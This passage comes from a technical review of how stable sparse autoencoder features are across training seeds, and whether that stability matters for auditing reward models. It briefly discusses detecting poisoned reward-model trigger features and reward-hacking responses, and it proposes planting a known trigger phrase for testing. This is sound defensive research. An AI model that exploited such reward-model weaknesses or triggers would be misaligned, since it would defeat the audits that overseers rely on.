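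This is good evidence that unstable features aren't random directions, but it doesn't show that they are interchangeable descriptions of the same thing. The region is large. Even a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of the squared length of a typical vector in 768 dimensions. Two SAEs could also share the region but miss different features within it. Gerasimov and colleagues say different choices of basis may not explain every unstable feature.

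### A simulation with 20 features in a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a low-dimensional region can make features unstable by simulating data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features, each with a strength of 1.

TopK SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly. The features they learned for the remaining 20 had a match in only about a quarter of the other runs and resembled the true features less closely. These features still spanned a low-dimensional space that was more similar between runs than expected by chance.

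The uniqueness theorems don't cover the 20 features. When eight features are active, the spark condition requires any 16 directions to be linearly independent, but any three directions in a plane are dependent. An SAE can therefore replace one combination of those directions with another.

Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the low match rate, though. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, a feature matches any direction within about 46 degrees on either side, which covers a quarter of the directions in the plane. If another run had 20 features pointing in random directions within the plane, at least one would match more than 99% of the time. A match rate of 25% suggests that each run learned only a few distinct directions in the plane, or that many of its features pointed partly outside it. The SAEs probably missed some true features as well as learning different directions.

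The data still contained information about the missing features. Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs on which exactly one unstable feature was active. If $\hat g$ is that feature's direction, then

$$h - \hat h + \hat g$$

removes the correctly identified features from the activation vector and leaves approximately the true feature $g$. Grouping these vectors into 20 clusters partly recovered the true directions. The method isn't ready for real models, because it requires knowing how many features to look for. Putting the recovered directions into the SAE and retraining its encoder also didn't improve reconstruction. But the simulation does show that a correct basis can exist and leave traces in the data without ordinary training finding it.

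### Concepts with no preferred directions

In other cases, there may be no correct basis to find. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts whose values form a continuous shape, or manifold. In the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, days of the week formed a circle and years formed a helix. Moving an activation vector along such a shape changed the model's answers smoothly, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, so the model seems to use these shapes.

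Their model of an activation vector is a sum of points on a few manifolds:

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i),$$

where $S$ is the set of concepts present, $m_i$ is a position on manifold $i$, and $f_i$ places it in activation space. An ordinary feature is the special case where the manifold is a straight ray.

If data is spread evenly around a circle, three features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can reproduce every point with at most two active at a time, and so can three features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest features from the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match. The two sets are equally accurate, and better training would not favor either one.

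According to Bhalla and colleagues, an SAE can represent a manifold either with a small, fixed group of features that together span it or by tiling it with features that each respond to one part. Tiling allows further variation, because the boundaries between the parts can fall in different places.

On Llama, five types of SAE mixed the two approaches. Reconstructing a shape well took many more features than the shape has dimensions, and the features overlapped. Among the features that represented years, some responded to a particular last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade.

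Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this freedom helps explain disagreement between seeds, but they compared different types of SAE. The directions agreed only weakly across types, though the activations agreed strongly on inputs from a single manifold. This result fits their explanation but doesn't test it directly, because changing the SAE's design could affect the features in ways that changing the seed doesn't.

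It is also unclear how many unstable features belong to manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues chose concepts that vary continuously, while a typical unstable feature in GPT-2 responds to a fragment of a word. In Bhalla and colleagues' data, formality and sentence length, which could both affect a reward, lay along straight lines. A line has an obvious direction for a feature to take, so separately trained dictionaries can differ less on it than on a circle.

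### Why do crowded features recur more often?

Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions are more stable than isolated ones, which different choices of basis don't obviously explain. Their test of activations also suggested that matched features are real counterparts, not just nearby directions in a shared region.

That test included only features that had matches, so it doesn't show what happened to the rest. Crowding is also a poor measure of how freely features can rotate. In the four-dimensional example, the features are at right angles to one another and have no close neighbours, yet a different set can replace all four. Bhalla and colleagues also note that the features spanning a manifold can be nearly perpendicular.

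Lim and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against the idea that crowded regions are interchangeable, but it is compatible with groups of isolated features rotating together. A more direct test would check whether the activations of one run's unmatched features predict those of the other run's unmatched features. If so, the two groups carry the same information in different directions. Otherwise, at least one SAE has failed to capture some information.

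### Pooling the features that recur

One way to make a dictionary more stable is to build it from features that several runs have already found. Gerasimov and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Train several SAEs with different seeds and collect all their features.
2. Drop any feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one already in the collection.
3. Estimate how often each remaining feature recurs across the runs.
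4. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 features that recur most often, and train it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features, and a modest number of source runs was enough to achieve this. Its features were slightly easier to explain (an average score of 0.85, compared with 0.82), but it scored lower on a test of how selectively features control a chosen concept (0.090, compared with 0.107). An SAE that started from the least frequently recurring features did worse than one that started from random weights.

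Pooling avoids much of the instability by leaving out most of the features that differ between runs. It doesn't determine the correct basis for the region those features cover. During the brief extra training, some features moved towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that the excluded directions are useful for reconstruction. Pooling also keeps any error that every run makes, such as the blend of citations and formal tone in the earlier example.

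For an audit, the main risk is losing a rare reward-relevant feature. If only one run in ten learns a separate feature for a poisoned reward model's trigger word, pooling will probably discard it. An auditor could search the full collection and use the pooled dictionary for summaries. The full method requires several complete SAE training runs, but these can be done in parallel.

### Ensembles of sparse autoencoders

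In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) keep every feature from several SAEs. Their first method, naive bagging, trains the SAEs from different starting weights and averages their reconstructions. This is equivalent to concatenating the dictionaries and dividing each feature's activation by the number of SAEs. Their second method, boosting, trains each new SAE on the part of the activation vector that the earlier ones failed to reconstruct, then sums the reconstructions.

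They compared ensembles of eight SAEs with a single SAE with the same total number of features. Stability here is the average cosine similarity between each feature and its best match anywhere in four other training runs of the same method.

| Method | Pythia-160M: stability | Pythia-160M: variance explained | Gemma-2-2B: stability | Gemma-2-2B: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wide SAE | 0.20 | 0.987 | 0.27 | 0.948 |
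| Naive bagging | 0.73 | 0.929 | 0.63 | 0.974 |
| Boosting | 0.68 | 0.998 | 0.58 | 0.995 |

The stability scores overstate the benefit of bagging. Bagging gives each feature more chances of a match without changing its direction, because the four other ensembles contain 32 SAEs in total. Suppose a feature appears in 10% of individual runs. It has a 34% chance of appearing in at least one of four runs and a 97% chance of appearing in at least one of 32, even though the feature itself is no more reliable.

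Ensembles can also hide the importance of a feature. If all eight SAEs have a flattery feature that adds 2 points to the score, bagging produces eight copies that each add 0.25, so removing one copy would make flattery look unimportant. Gadgil and colleagues saw signs of this when they tried to remove gender information from a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses. Deleting the 20 features most closely associated with gender recovered 2% of the accuracy lost to gender bias with bagging, 5% with the single wide SAE and 7% with boosting. They suggest that bagging left too many similar features in place.

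Removing duplicates, as Gerasimov and colleagues do, would reduce this problem. Boosting produces fewer duplicates, but its SAEs must be trained one after another, and each feature depends on what the earlier SAEs failed to reconstruct. Gadgil and colleagues justify both methods by their effect on reconstruction and leave to future work whether ensembles identify the correct features.

### Ordered features

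A different approach changes training so that a single run has fewer equally good solutions. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train an SAE to reconstruct its input from the first feature alone, the first two, the first three and so on. The loss for one input is

$$\sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\, \Big\| h - \sum_{j \le \ell} z_j a_j \Big\|^2,$$

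where $p(\ell)$ is the weight given to the first $\ell$ features. The most useful features should therefore come first. This extends an earlier design, the Matryoshka SAE, which does the same for a few group sizes and leaves the order within each group free.

They prove that training then recovers the true features in order of frequency, provided the dictionary is already unique apart from the order of its features. The theorem therefore removes only the ambiguity in order, which researchers can resolve by matching features after training.

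The theorem also seems to need an assumption about feature strength. Suppose one feature is active on 60% of inputs with a strength of 1, and a perpendicular one is active on 40% with a strength of 10. When only one feature is available, putting the stronger one first leaves a much smaller error, so that order gives a lower loss even though the stronger feature is rarer.

In a simulation with 100 true features in 80 dimensions, the ordered SAEs had an average similarity of 0.81 to the true features, compared with 0.48 for ordinary ones. Agreement between seeds rose less, from 0.57 to 0.66. The ordered SAEs also had less than a third of the ordinary SAEs' reconstruction error, so better optimisation may explain part of the gain. In a second simulation, Wang and colleagues found that ordered SAEs and the other designs had similar agreement.

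Results on language models were mixed. In dictionaries of 4,096 features trained on Gemma-2-2B, the early features agreed better across seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but the later features and the dictionary as a whole agreed worse. Reconstruction was also slightly worse, and training needs more computation because it covers many different prefixes.

When Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs on Pythia-70M with different texts but the same seed, agreement reached about 0.8, partly because the later features had barely moved from their shared starting positions. Dictionaries trained from the same seed can therefore agree closely even where they have learned very little.

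HierarchicalTopK, a related design with a clearer benefit, trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, 72% of its features were stable and 3% were unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK at $k = 64$. Variance explained fell only from 0.89 to 0.88. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that having to work at several sparsity levels leaves the SAE with fewer equivalent solutions. They didn't test whether the remaining solutions are closer to the model's own features.

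### Tying features to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where features can point. They first use K-means clustering to summarise the training activations as 32,000 typical points, or centroids. Each feature's direction must then be close to a weighted average of the centroids $c_i$:

$$a_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, c_i + \lambda_j, \qquad w_{ji} \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_{ji} = 1.$$

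The SAE learns the weights $w_{ji}$ and a small correction $\lambda_j$, while the centroids stay fixed. This is meant to stop features from pointing in directions unrelated to the data.

On the image model DINOv2, this raised agreement between seeds from 0.54 to 0.93 and barely affected reconstruction, with 89.3% of the variance explained against 89.5% for TopK. An older method, convex non-negative matrix factorisation, was just as stable but explained only 55% of the variance.

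Some of this agreement may come from a shared starting point. In Fel and colleagues' outline of the code, each feature begins at one of the centroids. If all runs use the same centroids, they start with identical dictionaries, even when their seeds differ. Recomputing the centroids for each run on a different sample of data would be a stricter test.

The restriction may also be weaker than it appears. Fel and colleagues standardised the activations before training. If that gave every coordinate an average of zero, the centroids surround the origin, so for any direction, some weighted average of them points that way. The restriction would then limit a feature's length but not its direction.

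Unlike most studies of stability on real models, Fel and colleagues checked the features against known answers, the directions that image classifiers use to recognise each class. In dictionaries of about 32,000 features, the average similarity between each class direction and its nearest feature rose from 0.17 to 0.56 for ConvNeXt, from 0.31 to 0.62 for ResNet and from 0.29 to 0.50 for ViT. But this test may favour archetypal SAEs, because clusters of image activations often correspond to classes.

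Another test used SAEs trained on collages of four objects and checked whether a single feature could detect each object. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94% for archetypal SAEs and 81% for TopK. The TopK result is weak because each collage contains only four of 20 possible objects, so always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time. The archetypal result suggests that these SAEs find the objects better, in addition to learning the same features more consistently.

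All of these results come from image models. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text activations, they couldn't get competitive reconstruction. The method is therefore promising but not yet practical for reward models.

### Training SAEs to agree

Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, train several SAEs together and penalise them for having different features. They add

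$$\alpha\,(1 - \text{MMCS})$$

to the loss, where MMCS is the average best-match cosine similarity between the dictionaries, averaged over all pairs, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. They also restart an SAE from new random weights if too many of its features are inactive early in training.

Mutual regularisation is based on the idea that features shared between SAEs are more likely to be true ones. In a simulation with 512 true features, similarity between two ordinary SAEs had a correlation of 0.63 with similarity to the true features. However, each SAE had about 5 to 15 features that closely matched features in the other SAE but no true feature. Most of these were rarely active. Mutual regularisation removed this group and recovered more of the true features.

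On GPT-2, the penalty lowered reconstruction error from 0.00160 to 0.00132 at $k = 6$ but raised it from 0.00105 to 0.00114 at $k = 30$. Marks and colleagues trained these SAEs on only 2 million tokens, and the SAEs were of poor quality. With or without the penalty, replacing the original activations with the reconstructions raised the language model's loss from 3.1 to about 10.

Mutual regularisation also means the SAEs are no longer independent. If two SAEs match because the loss forced them to, their agreement is weak evidence about the reward model. To get independent evidence, an auditor would have to train two separate groups of SAEs and compare features between them. Even then, the penalty could make each group settle on the same wrong feature, and the extra training would at least double the compute.

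### Changing the loss, the encoder or the text

Ordinary training may also leave some features unstable because they have little effect on the loss. Squared error gives little weight to directions in which activations hardly vary, so the SAE has little reason to represent them accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with the loss

$$e^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\, e,$$

where $e$ is the reconstruction error, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary squared error. With $\alpha = 1$ and a negligible $\lambda$, an error along a direction with variance 0.01 counts 100 times as much as an equal error along a direction with variance 1.

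Raising $\alpha$ reduced instability, which supports the explanation, but it also substantially lowered the variance explained. The SAE was fitting small variations better and large ones worse. Whether that is worthwhile for a reward model depends on which variations the reward head uses.

*Aligned Training* (2026) constrains the encoder by requiring each feature's encoder weights $v$ and decoder direction $u$ to satisfy $v \cdot u = 1$. If $u = (1,0)$ and the unconstrained encoder weights are $(0.4, 0.3)$, the method changes them to $(1, 0.3)$. Each feature then responds to its own direction with the correct strength, ignoring the encoder's bias and interference from other features. The constraint adds no parameters and is meant to steer training away from poor solutions. But it doesn't determine the direction $u$, so two runs could satisfy it with different dictionaries.

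Cho and colleagues' FaithfulSAE method trains sparse dictionaries on text that the language model itself generates. They report that this improves agreement between seeds, although in the comparison described earlier the gain depended on the model and the alternative training text.

Suitable text can supply evidence that helps identify the right features, which a shared starting point can't. For example, it can include cases where two related properties occur separately. Text that a model generates may not contain such cases. A reward model produces only a score, so an auditor would have to generate text with a related language model, such as the one that developers are training with the reward model. That model's responses may become less varied as training continues.

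## Does relevance to reward make a feature more likely to recur?

Relevance to the reward doesn't by itself make a feature more likely to recur, because ordinary SAE training doesn't use the reward score. Reward-relevant features may still recur more often than others if they also tend to be common or strongly active. In language models, features that recur affect the output more, on average, than those that don't. Nobody seems to have tested whether this holds in reward models, and rare features with large effects on the score are likely to be an exception.

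### The SAE's loss ignores the score

Suppose an SAE leaves out a feature that is perpendicular to all the others. On each input where the feature should be active, the squared error rises by $z^2$, where $z$ is the feature's activation. If the feature should be active on a share $p$ of the training inputs, leaving it out raises the average squared error by $p z^2$.

With a linear reward head, the feature's effect on the score is $z\,(w \cdot a)$, as before. If $w$ has length one, $w \cdot a$ is the cosine similarity between $w$ and $a$, or the feature's alignment with the reward. This alignment doesn't appear in $p z^2$.

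Compare a feature for a rare trigger phrase with one for bulleted lists:

| | Trigger feature | List feature |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs, $p$ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Activation, $z$ | 3 | 1 |
| Alignment, $w \cdot a$ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Effect on the score when active | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Cost of leaving it out, $p z^2$ | 0.0009 | 0.05 |
| Average effect over all inputs | 0.00015 | 0.005 |

When active, the trigger feature moves the score 15 times as much as the list feature does, but leaving it out increases the SAE's loss only about 1/56 as much. If a dictionary has room for only one of the two, training therefore favours the list feature regardless of the seed.

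The list feature also has the larger average effect on the score, so prioritizing it is reasonable for describing typical responses, but less so for predicting what happens when developers train a language model on the score. That model can learn to produce whatever activates the trigger feature, and the feature might then be active in far more than one response in 10,000.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a real example of the mismatch from the language model Gemma-2-9B. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing one feature raised this to 0.403, while removing a second barely changed it. But the second feature's contribution to the activations was four times as long as the first's, so leaving it out would add roughly 16 times as much squared error. Guo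 et al. picked the example after seeing their results, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

A feature's frequency also depends on which tokens the SAE is trained on. The reward head uses only the last token's vector, but most SAEs are trained on every token. Each vector in these models depends only on the text up to that point, so most of the SAE's training vectors represent unfinished responses. A feature that is active only at the end of each 200-token response has a frequency of 0.5%. If the responses had ten sentences each, training only on the last token of each sentence, as Zhang and colleagues did, would raise the feature's frequency to 10% and multiply its weight in the loss by 20.

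### What a match guarantees about the sign

Suppose a feature with direction $a$ has a match with direction $b$ in another dictionary. Let $\rho = w \cdot a$ be the feature's alignment and $c = a \cdot b$ the cosine similarity of the match, with all three vectors of length one. The match's alignment is then

$$w \cdot b = c\rho + t\sqrt{(1-c^2)(1-\rho^2)}, \qquad -1 \le t \le 1,$$

where $t$ is the cosine similarity between the parts of $b$ and $w$ that are perpendicular to $a$. The worst case for a feature that raises the score is $t = -1$. The match is certain to raise the score too only if $c\rho$ exceeds the square root, which simplifies to

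$$c > \sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

For $\rho = 0.3$ the limit is 0.954, far stricter than the usual cut-off of 0.7. A feature with this alignment is about 73 degrees from $w$, so turning it another 17 degrees away from $w$ can make its effect zero. A match at 0.7 allows a turn of up to 46 degrees.

This is the worst case. If the difference between $a$ and $b$ is random, $t$ is close to zero in a high-dimensional space. With 4,096 dimensions its standard deviation is about 1/64, or 0.016, which gives the figures in the last column:

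| Alignment of the feature | Match needed to guarantee the sign | Possible alignment of a match at 0.7 | Alignment if the difference is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.997 | −0.66 to 0.77 | 0.056 ± 0.011 |
| 0.3 | 0.954 | −0.47 to 0.89 | 0.21 ± 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.866 | −0.27 to 0.97 | 0.35 ± 0.010 |

At an alignment of 0.3, the expected value is about 20 standard deviations above zero, so the match almost always has the same sign, though the effect per unit of activation shrinks by 30%. The sign becomes unreliable only for features that hardly affect the score. A feature with an alignment of 0.016, typical of a random direction, would have a match of the opposite sign about 16% of the time.

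In *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, Nadaf (2026) measured alignments with the reward head in two models with 4,096-dimensional activations. Nadaf estimated directions for six concepts (agreement, verbosity, helpfulness, formality, confidence and hedging) from contrasting pairs of texts. Their alignments ranged from 0.245 to 0.340 in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate objectives, none exceeded 0.080 in absolute value. These are directions for concepts, not SAE features, but they suggest that the table covers realistic values.

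The Skywork figures also suggest that differences between runs may not be random with respect to $w$. All six concepts had positive alignments, even confidence and hedging, which are close to opposites, so the directions probably share a component that the reward head responds to. If a feature in one run contains some of another rewarded feature that its match lacks, $t$ could be much larger than 0.016.

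The earlier example of a parent feature for safety topics and a child feature for refusals can show this. Let the two directions be perpendicular, with alignments of 0.34 for safety topics and 0.3 for refusals. Another SAE could represent the refusal feature as 0.7 times its original direction minus 0.714 times the safety direction. The two refusal features match at 0.7, but the new one has an alignment of

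$$0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.714 \times 0.34 = -0.03.$$

An auditor with this dictionary would find that refusals slightly lower the score, although the total for the two features needn't change.

Anyone who has both dictionaries and the reward head can compute $w \cdot a$ and $w \cdot b$ directly, without running the network again, instead of relying on the guarantee. The guarantee matters when a study reports only how many features match.

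### The same total, divided differently

Features that span the same plane can divide a score in different ways. Let $w = (1,-1)$, which is easier to work with here than a vector of length one, and let the activation vector be $h = (1,1)$. One SAE has features along the axes, $a_1 = (1,0)$ and $a_2 = (0,1)$. Both have an activation of 1, and their attributions are

$$1 \times (w \cdot a_1) = +1, \qquad 1 \times (w \cdot a_2) = -1.$$

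Another SAE has features rotated by 45 degrees, $b_1 = (0.707, 0.707)$ and $b_2 = (0.707, -0.707)$, so $h$ is 1.414 times $b_1$. Both attributions are zero, because $b_1$ is perpendicular to $w$ and $b_2$ is inactive.

The first auditor would report that one feature raises the score by a point and another lowers it by a point. The second would report that neither feature in their dictionary affects the score. Both reconstructions are exact, and one-to-one matching pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$ at a cosine similarity of 0.707. Every feature therefore counts as recurring, even though the attributions differ within each pair.

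The total is zero in both dictionaries, and this holds in general. For any group of features $G$,

$$\sum_{j \in G} z_j\,(w \cdot a_j) = w \cdot \sum_{j \in G} z_j a_j.$$

The right-hand side depends only on the part of the activation vector that the group reconstructs, so two groups that reconstruct the same part have the same total attribution, even if they contain different numbers of features.

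Gerasimov and colleagues found unstable features in similar subspaces in every run. If two runs' unstable features reconstruct the same part of each activation vector, their total attribution in each run is repeatable even though their individual attributions aren't. The totals could differ if the runs captured different features within the shared subspace.

### Middle layers have no fixed reward direction

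For an SAE on a middle layer, the gradient $\nabla_h r$ replaces $w$, as in attribution patching. The argument about totals still works for a single input, but the gradient changes from one input to the next, so a feature no longer has a single alignment.

Suppose the later layers compute $r = h_1 h_2$, where $h_1$ measures how apologetic a response is and $h_2$ is positive if the user has pointed out a mistake and negative otherwise. The gradient along the apology direction is $h_2$, so an apology raises the score if the user has pointed out a mistake and lowers it otherwise. Two auditors who used different prompts could therefore disagree about the sign of its effect.

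The sum of separate ablations can also depend on the dictionary. At $h = (1,1)$ the score is 1. With features along the axes, removing either one lowers the score by 1, so the two ablations add up to 2. With the features turned by 45 degrees, only $b_1$ is active and removing it lowers the score by 1, so the ablations add up to 1. In both dictionaries, gradient attributions add up to 2, and removing both features together lowers the score by 1. To compare groups of features at a middle layer, an auditor should therefore ablate each group as a whole or use gradients for both groups.

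Guo and colleagues show that multiplying a feature's average activation by the average gradient doesn't give the average effect of an intervention either, because that effect also includes the covariance between the size of the change and the gradient. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on half the prompts, where the gradient along its direction is +1, and is inactive on the other half, where the gradient is −1. Its average activation is 1 and the average gradient is 0, so their product suggests no effect, but the average of activation times gradient is 1.

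When the calculation used each prompt's own gradient, it correctly predicted the sign of the effect for 91% to 97% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect, in four pairings of a language model with an SAE. Predictions from a regression of the output on the feature's activation were right for only 17% to 35%. These experiments measured the probability of an answer instead of a reward, but the same calculation applies to a score.

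Using $w$ itself at a middle layer is riskier. Nadaf multiplied each layer's activation vector by the reward head's weights to see where the score difference between two responses appears. On Skywork, the difference reached half its final value only about 90% of the way through the network. Nadaf also ranked 64 components by how much each contributes directly along $w$, and again by how much the score changes when the component's activations are swapped between the two responses. The two rankings had an average correlation of −0.26 on Skywork and −0.03 on ArmoRM.

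That comparison used only one pair of responses for each of three categories, so the exact figures are unreliable. They still support the earlier warning against judging a middle-layer feature's importance by $w \cdot a$.

### Stable features matter more to a language model's output

Gerasimov and colleagues come closest to testing whether important features recur. They set groups of features in their GPT-2 dictionaries to zero and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. They then fed the degraded reconstruction back into the language model and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.

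Stable features are active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. To compensate, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, choosing them at random and repeating each test ten times. This more than offsets the difference, since four unstable features are together active about 1.6 times as often as one stable feature.

Removing the stable features still did much more damage on both measures. Removing many unstable ones reduced the variance explained only slightly and had a modest effect on next-token predictions. The result held when the researchers rescaled the damaged reconstruction to its original length, so it wasn't just caused by shortening the vector.

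This is good evidence that the features a single SAE run is likely to miss have little effect on a language model's typical output, but weaker evidence that importance to the output makes a feature recur. The test adjusts for how often features are active but not for how strongly, and stable features more often have high activations. Leaving out a strongly active feature increases reconstruction error more, so each run is more likely to learn it, whether or not later layers use it. Lim and colleagues' finding that this increase in error predicts stability fairly well fits this explanation. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare features with the same frequency and strength but different effects on the output.

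Averages also hide rare effects. If removing a feature raises the loss by 2 on one token in 10,000, the average loss rises by only 0.0002. So a reward model's trigger feature could be in the unstable group without noticeably changing the result.

Reward-relevant features might be more likely to recur across SAEs trained on reward models than across those trained on language models. Training on preferences has to move the last hidden state along $w$ to separate good responses from bad ones. This might make features that raise the reward more strongly active at that layer, which would give them more weight in the SAE's loss. The effect would help less with a rare trigger than with common properties such as refusals, because $p$ stays small for the trigger.

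### Training SAEs on the output

If the loss ignores what matters to the output, an obvious remedy is to change the loss. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this for language models in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They replace the activation vector with the SAE's output, run the rest of the network, and penalise any change in the predicted next-token probabilities. This end-to-end SAE doesn't have to reconstruct the original vector. In another version, they also penalise changes in the activations at later layers.

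They trained all three types with an L1 penalty on layer 6 of GPT-2, using dictionaries of 46,080 features. The table compares SAEs that harmed the language model's predictions by similar amounts:

| What the SAE has to preserve | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in the model's loss | Similar features across seeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 | Yes |
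| Final predictions | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 | No |
| Final predictions and later activations | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 | Yes |

Training on the final predictions alone produced a much more compact description, but the features differed considerably between seeds. Braun and colleagues suggest that many sets of features lead to the same predictions by different routes through the network. Adding the later activations to the loss restored agreement between seeds and kept most of the gain in compactness.

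So making features more relevant to the output can make them less repeatable. The problem should be worse for a reward model, because a single score constrains an SAE far less than a probability for every possible next token. With a linear head, a loss based only on the score would constrain only $w \cdot \hat h$. Each feature's component perpendicular to $w$ could be almost anything without changing the loss. An SAE could even reproduce every score perfectly with just two features, one along $w$ and one opposite to it, without explaining any of the scores.

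Riggs and Brinkmann suggested a compromise in 2024, after finding that most features in their preference model didn't matter for the reward. They proposed training a small SAE on reconstruction and the reward difference together. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use a loss of this kind:

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\,(w \cdot h - w \cdot \hat h)^2.$$

Their SAE takes as input the vector just before the linear head of a reward model that they inferred by comparing a language model's responses before and after RLHF. The extra term also addresses a problem with ordinary SAEs, whose reconstruction error can contain a large part of the score.

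The extra term helps a rare feature less than one might expect. Leaving out a perpendicular feature now costs $p z^2 (1 + \lambda\rho^2)$. For the trigger and list features, the costs are

$$0.0009\,(1 + 0.25\lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.05\,(1 + 0.01\lambda).$$

With $\lambda = 10$, leaving out the list feature raises the loss about 17 times as much as leaving out the trigger feature, down from 56. With $\lambda = 100$ the ratio is about 4. It never falls below 2.2, however large $\lambda$ becomes, because the list feature is so common that it also accounts for more of the squared error in the score. A very large $\lambda$ would also bring back the problem with end-to-end training, because the reconstruction term would have little effect on the loss.

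Showing the SAE more texts with the trigger would work better, since this raises $p$ directly. The two features would have equal weight in the ordinary loss if the trigger appeared in one input in 180 instead of one in 10,000. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could oversample responses with unusually high or low scores. Nagilla and colleagues similarly chose their SAE's training texts by reward, and they suggested weighting the loss by reward but didn't try it. Their results show the risk of selecting texts this way, because the features they found mostly reflected whether a solution was complete.

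Beigi and colleagues used their SAE to find features that were unusually active in responses known to exploit the reward. The combined contribution of these features distinguished such responses from others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the reward itself. For a reward model biased towards length, they flagged 22 features, including eight for verbose elaboration and six for restating the same point. These features are useful but may not recur, since an SAE trained with another seed might divide verbosity among a different number of features, with different attributions. Beigi and colleagues ran their reward-inference experiments with three seeds, but they didn't compare SAE features between seeds.

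### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained SAEs from different seeds on one reward model and compared their features' attributions. Research on SAEs and reward models has mostly had other aims. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses formatting-related features to reduce formatting bias in existing reward models. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) trains SAEs on each layer of two process reward models, which score individual solution steps, to find features that differ between normal and reward-hacking examples. Nadaf's library can compute $w \cdot a$ for every feature of an SAE, but Nadaf lists that analysis as future work.

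The closest study on a language model is *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), which ablates features of Gemma-2-2B and tests whether their ranking by causal effect would stay the same in a different dictionary. Its six SAEs all start from the same seed, so that a given feature number refers to roughly the same feature in each. Dictionaries trained from different seeds would be less alike, so the instability it measures is a lower bound on the instability across seeds.

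An experiment on a reward model could go as follows:

1. Choose an open reward model with a single linear head, such as Skywork, and train ten SAEs on the vector that the head reads. Change only the seed. Train another ten with the data in a different order each time, since a shared order probably makes dictionaries agree more.
2. For each feature, record how often it recurs in the other nine runs, its frequency $p_j$, its average squared activation when active $s_j$, and its alignment $\rho_j$.
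3. On new preference pairs, compute each feature's attribution to the score difference, and compare it with that of its match.
4. Compare the total attribution of all the unmatched features in each run, and the part of the score difference that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

The answer to this section's question would come from a regression such as

$$\log\frac{q_j}{1-q_j} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log p_j + \beta_2 \log s_j + \beta_3 \log|\rho_j|,$$

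where $q_j$ is the probability that feature $j$ recurs. A positive $\beta_3$ would mean that, among features with the same frequency and strength, the ones more aligned with the reward recur more often. The same regression should be run with $w$ replaced by other directions along which the activations vary about as much. If those directions give an equally large $\beta_3$, the explanation is the amount of variation and not the reward.

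The matched pairs would also show whether differences between runs are random with respect to $w$. For each pair, one can solve the earlier formula for $t$, then compute the standard deviation of $t$ across pairs. If it is close to 0.016, an effect will nearly always have the same sign in both runs. If it is closer to 0.3, then for many features a match at 0.7 is little evidence that the signs agree.

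Ten runs give 45 pairs of dictionaries, but the pairs aren't independent, because each run appears in nine of them. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* treats such comparisons as dependent and reports every score next to the score for random dictionaries. The experiment should do both. Nadaf estimates that training an SAE on a single layer of Skywork takes 8 to 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor, so ten would take a manageable 80 to 240 hours.

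A regression over the whole dictionary could miss rare features. To test these, researchers could poison a second reward model so that a known phrase changes its score. They could then vary how often the phrase appears in the SAE's training text, from one input in 10,000 to one in 100, and count how many of the ten runs learn a separate feature for it.

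## Which claims about what a reward model values survive retraining the dictionary?

A claim that a change of wording raises the score survives any retraining, because it can be tested without a dictionary. A claim about one feature's weight survives only if other dictionaries contain the same feature with a similar effect. Retraining cannot show that nothing else affects the score. The table orders five kinds of claim by how much they depend on identifiable features and illustrates each with an invented audit-report sentence.

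| Claim | Sentence in an audit report | How a second dictionary could undermine it | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change of wording raises the score | "Adding a compliment raises the score by 2 points on average." | It couldn't, because the test uses no dictionary | Scores of edited texts that differ only in the compliment |
| Some direction carries the effect | "One direction at layer 20 carries the effect of compliments." | No single feature lies along that direction | Removing the direction cancels this effect on new texts and leaves others in place |
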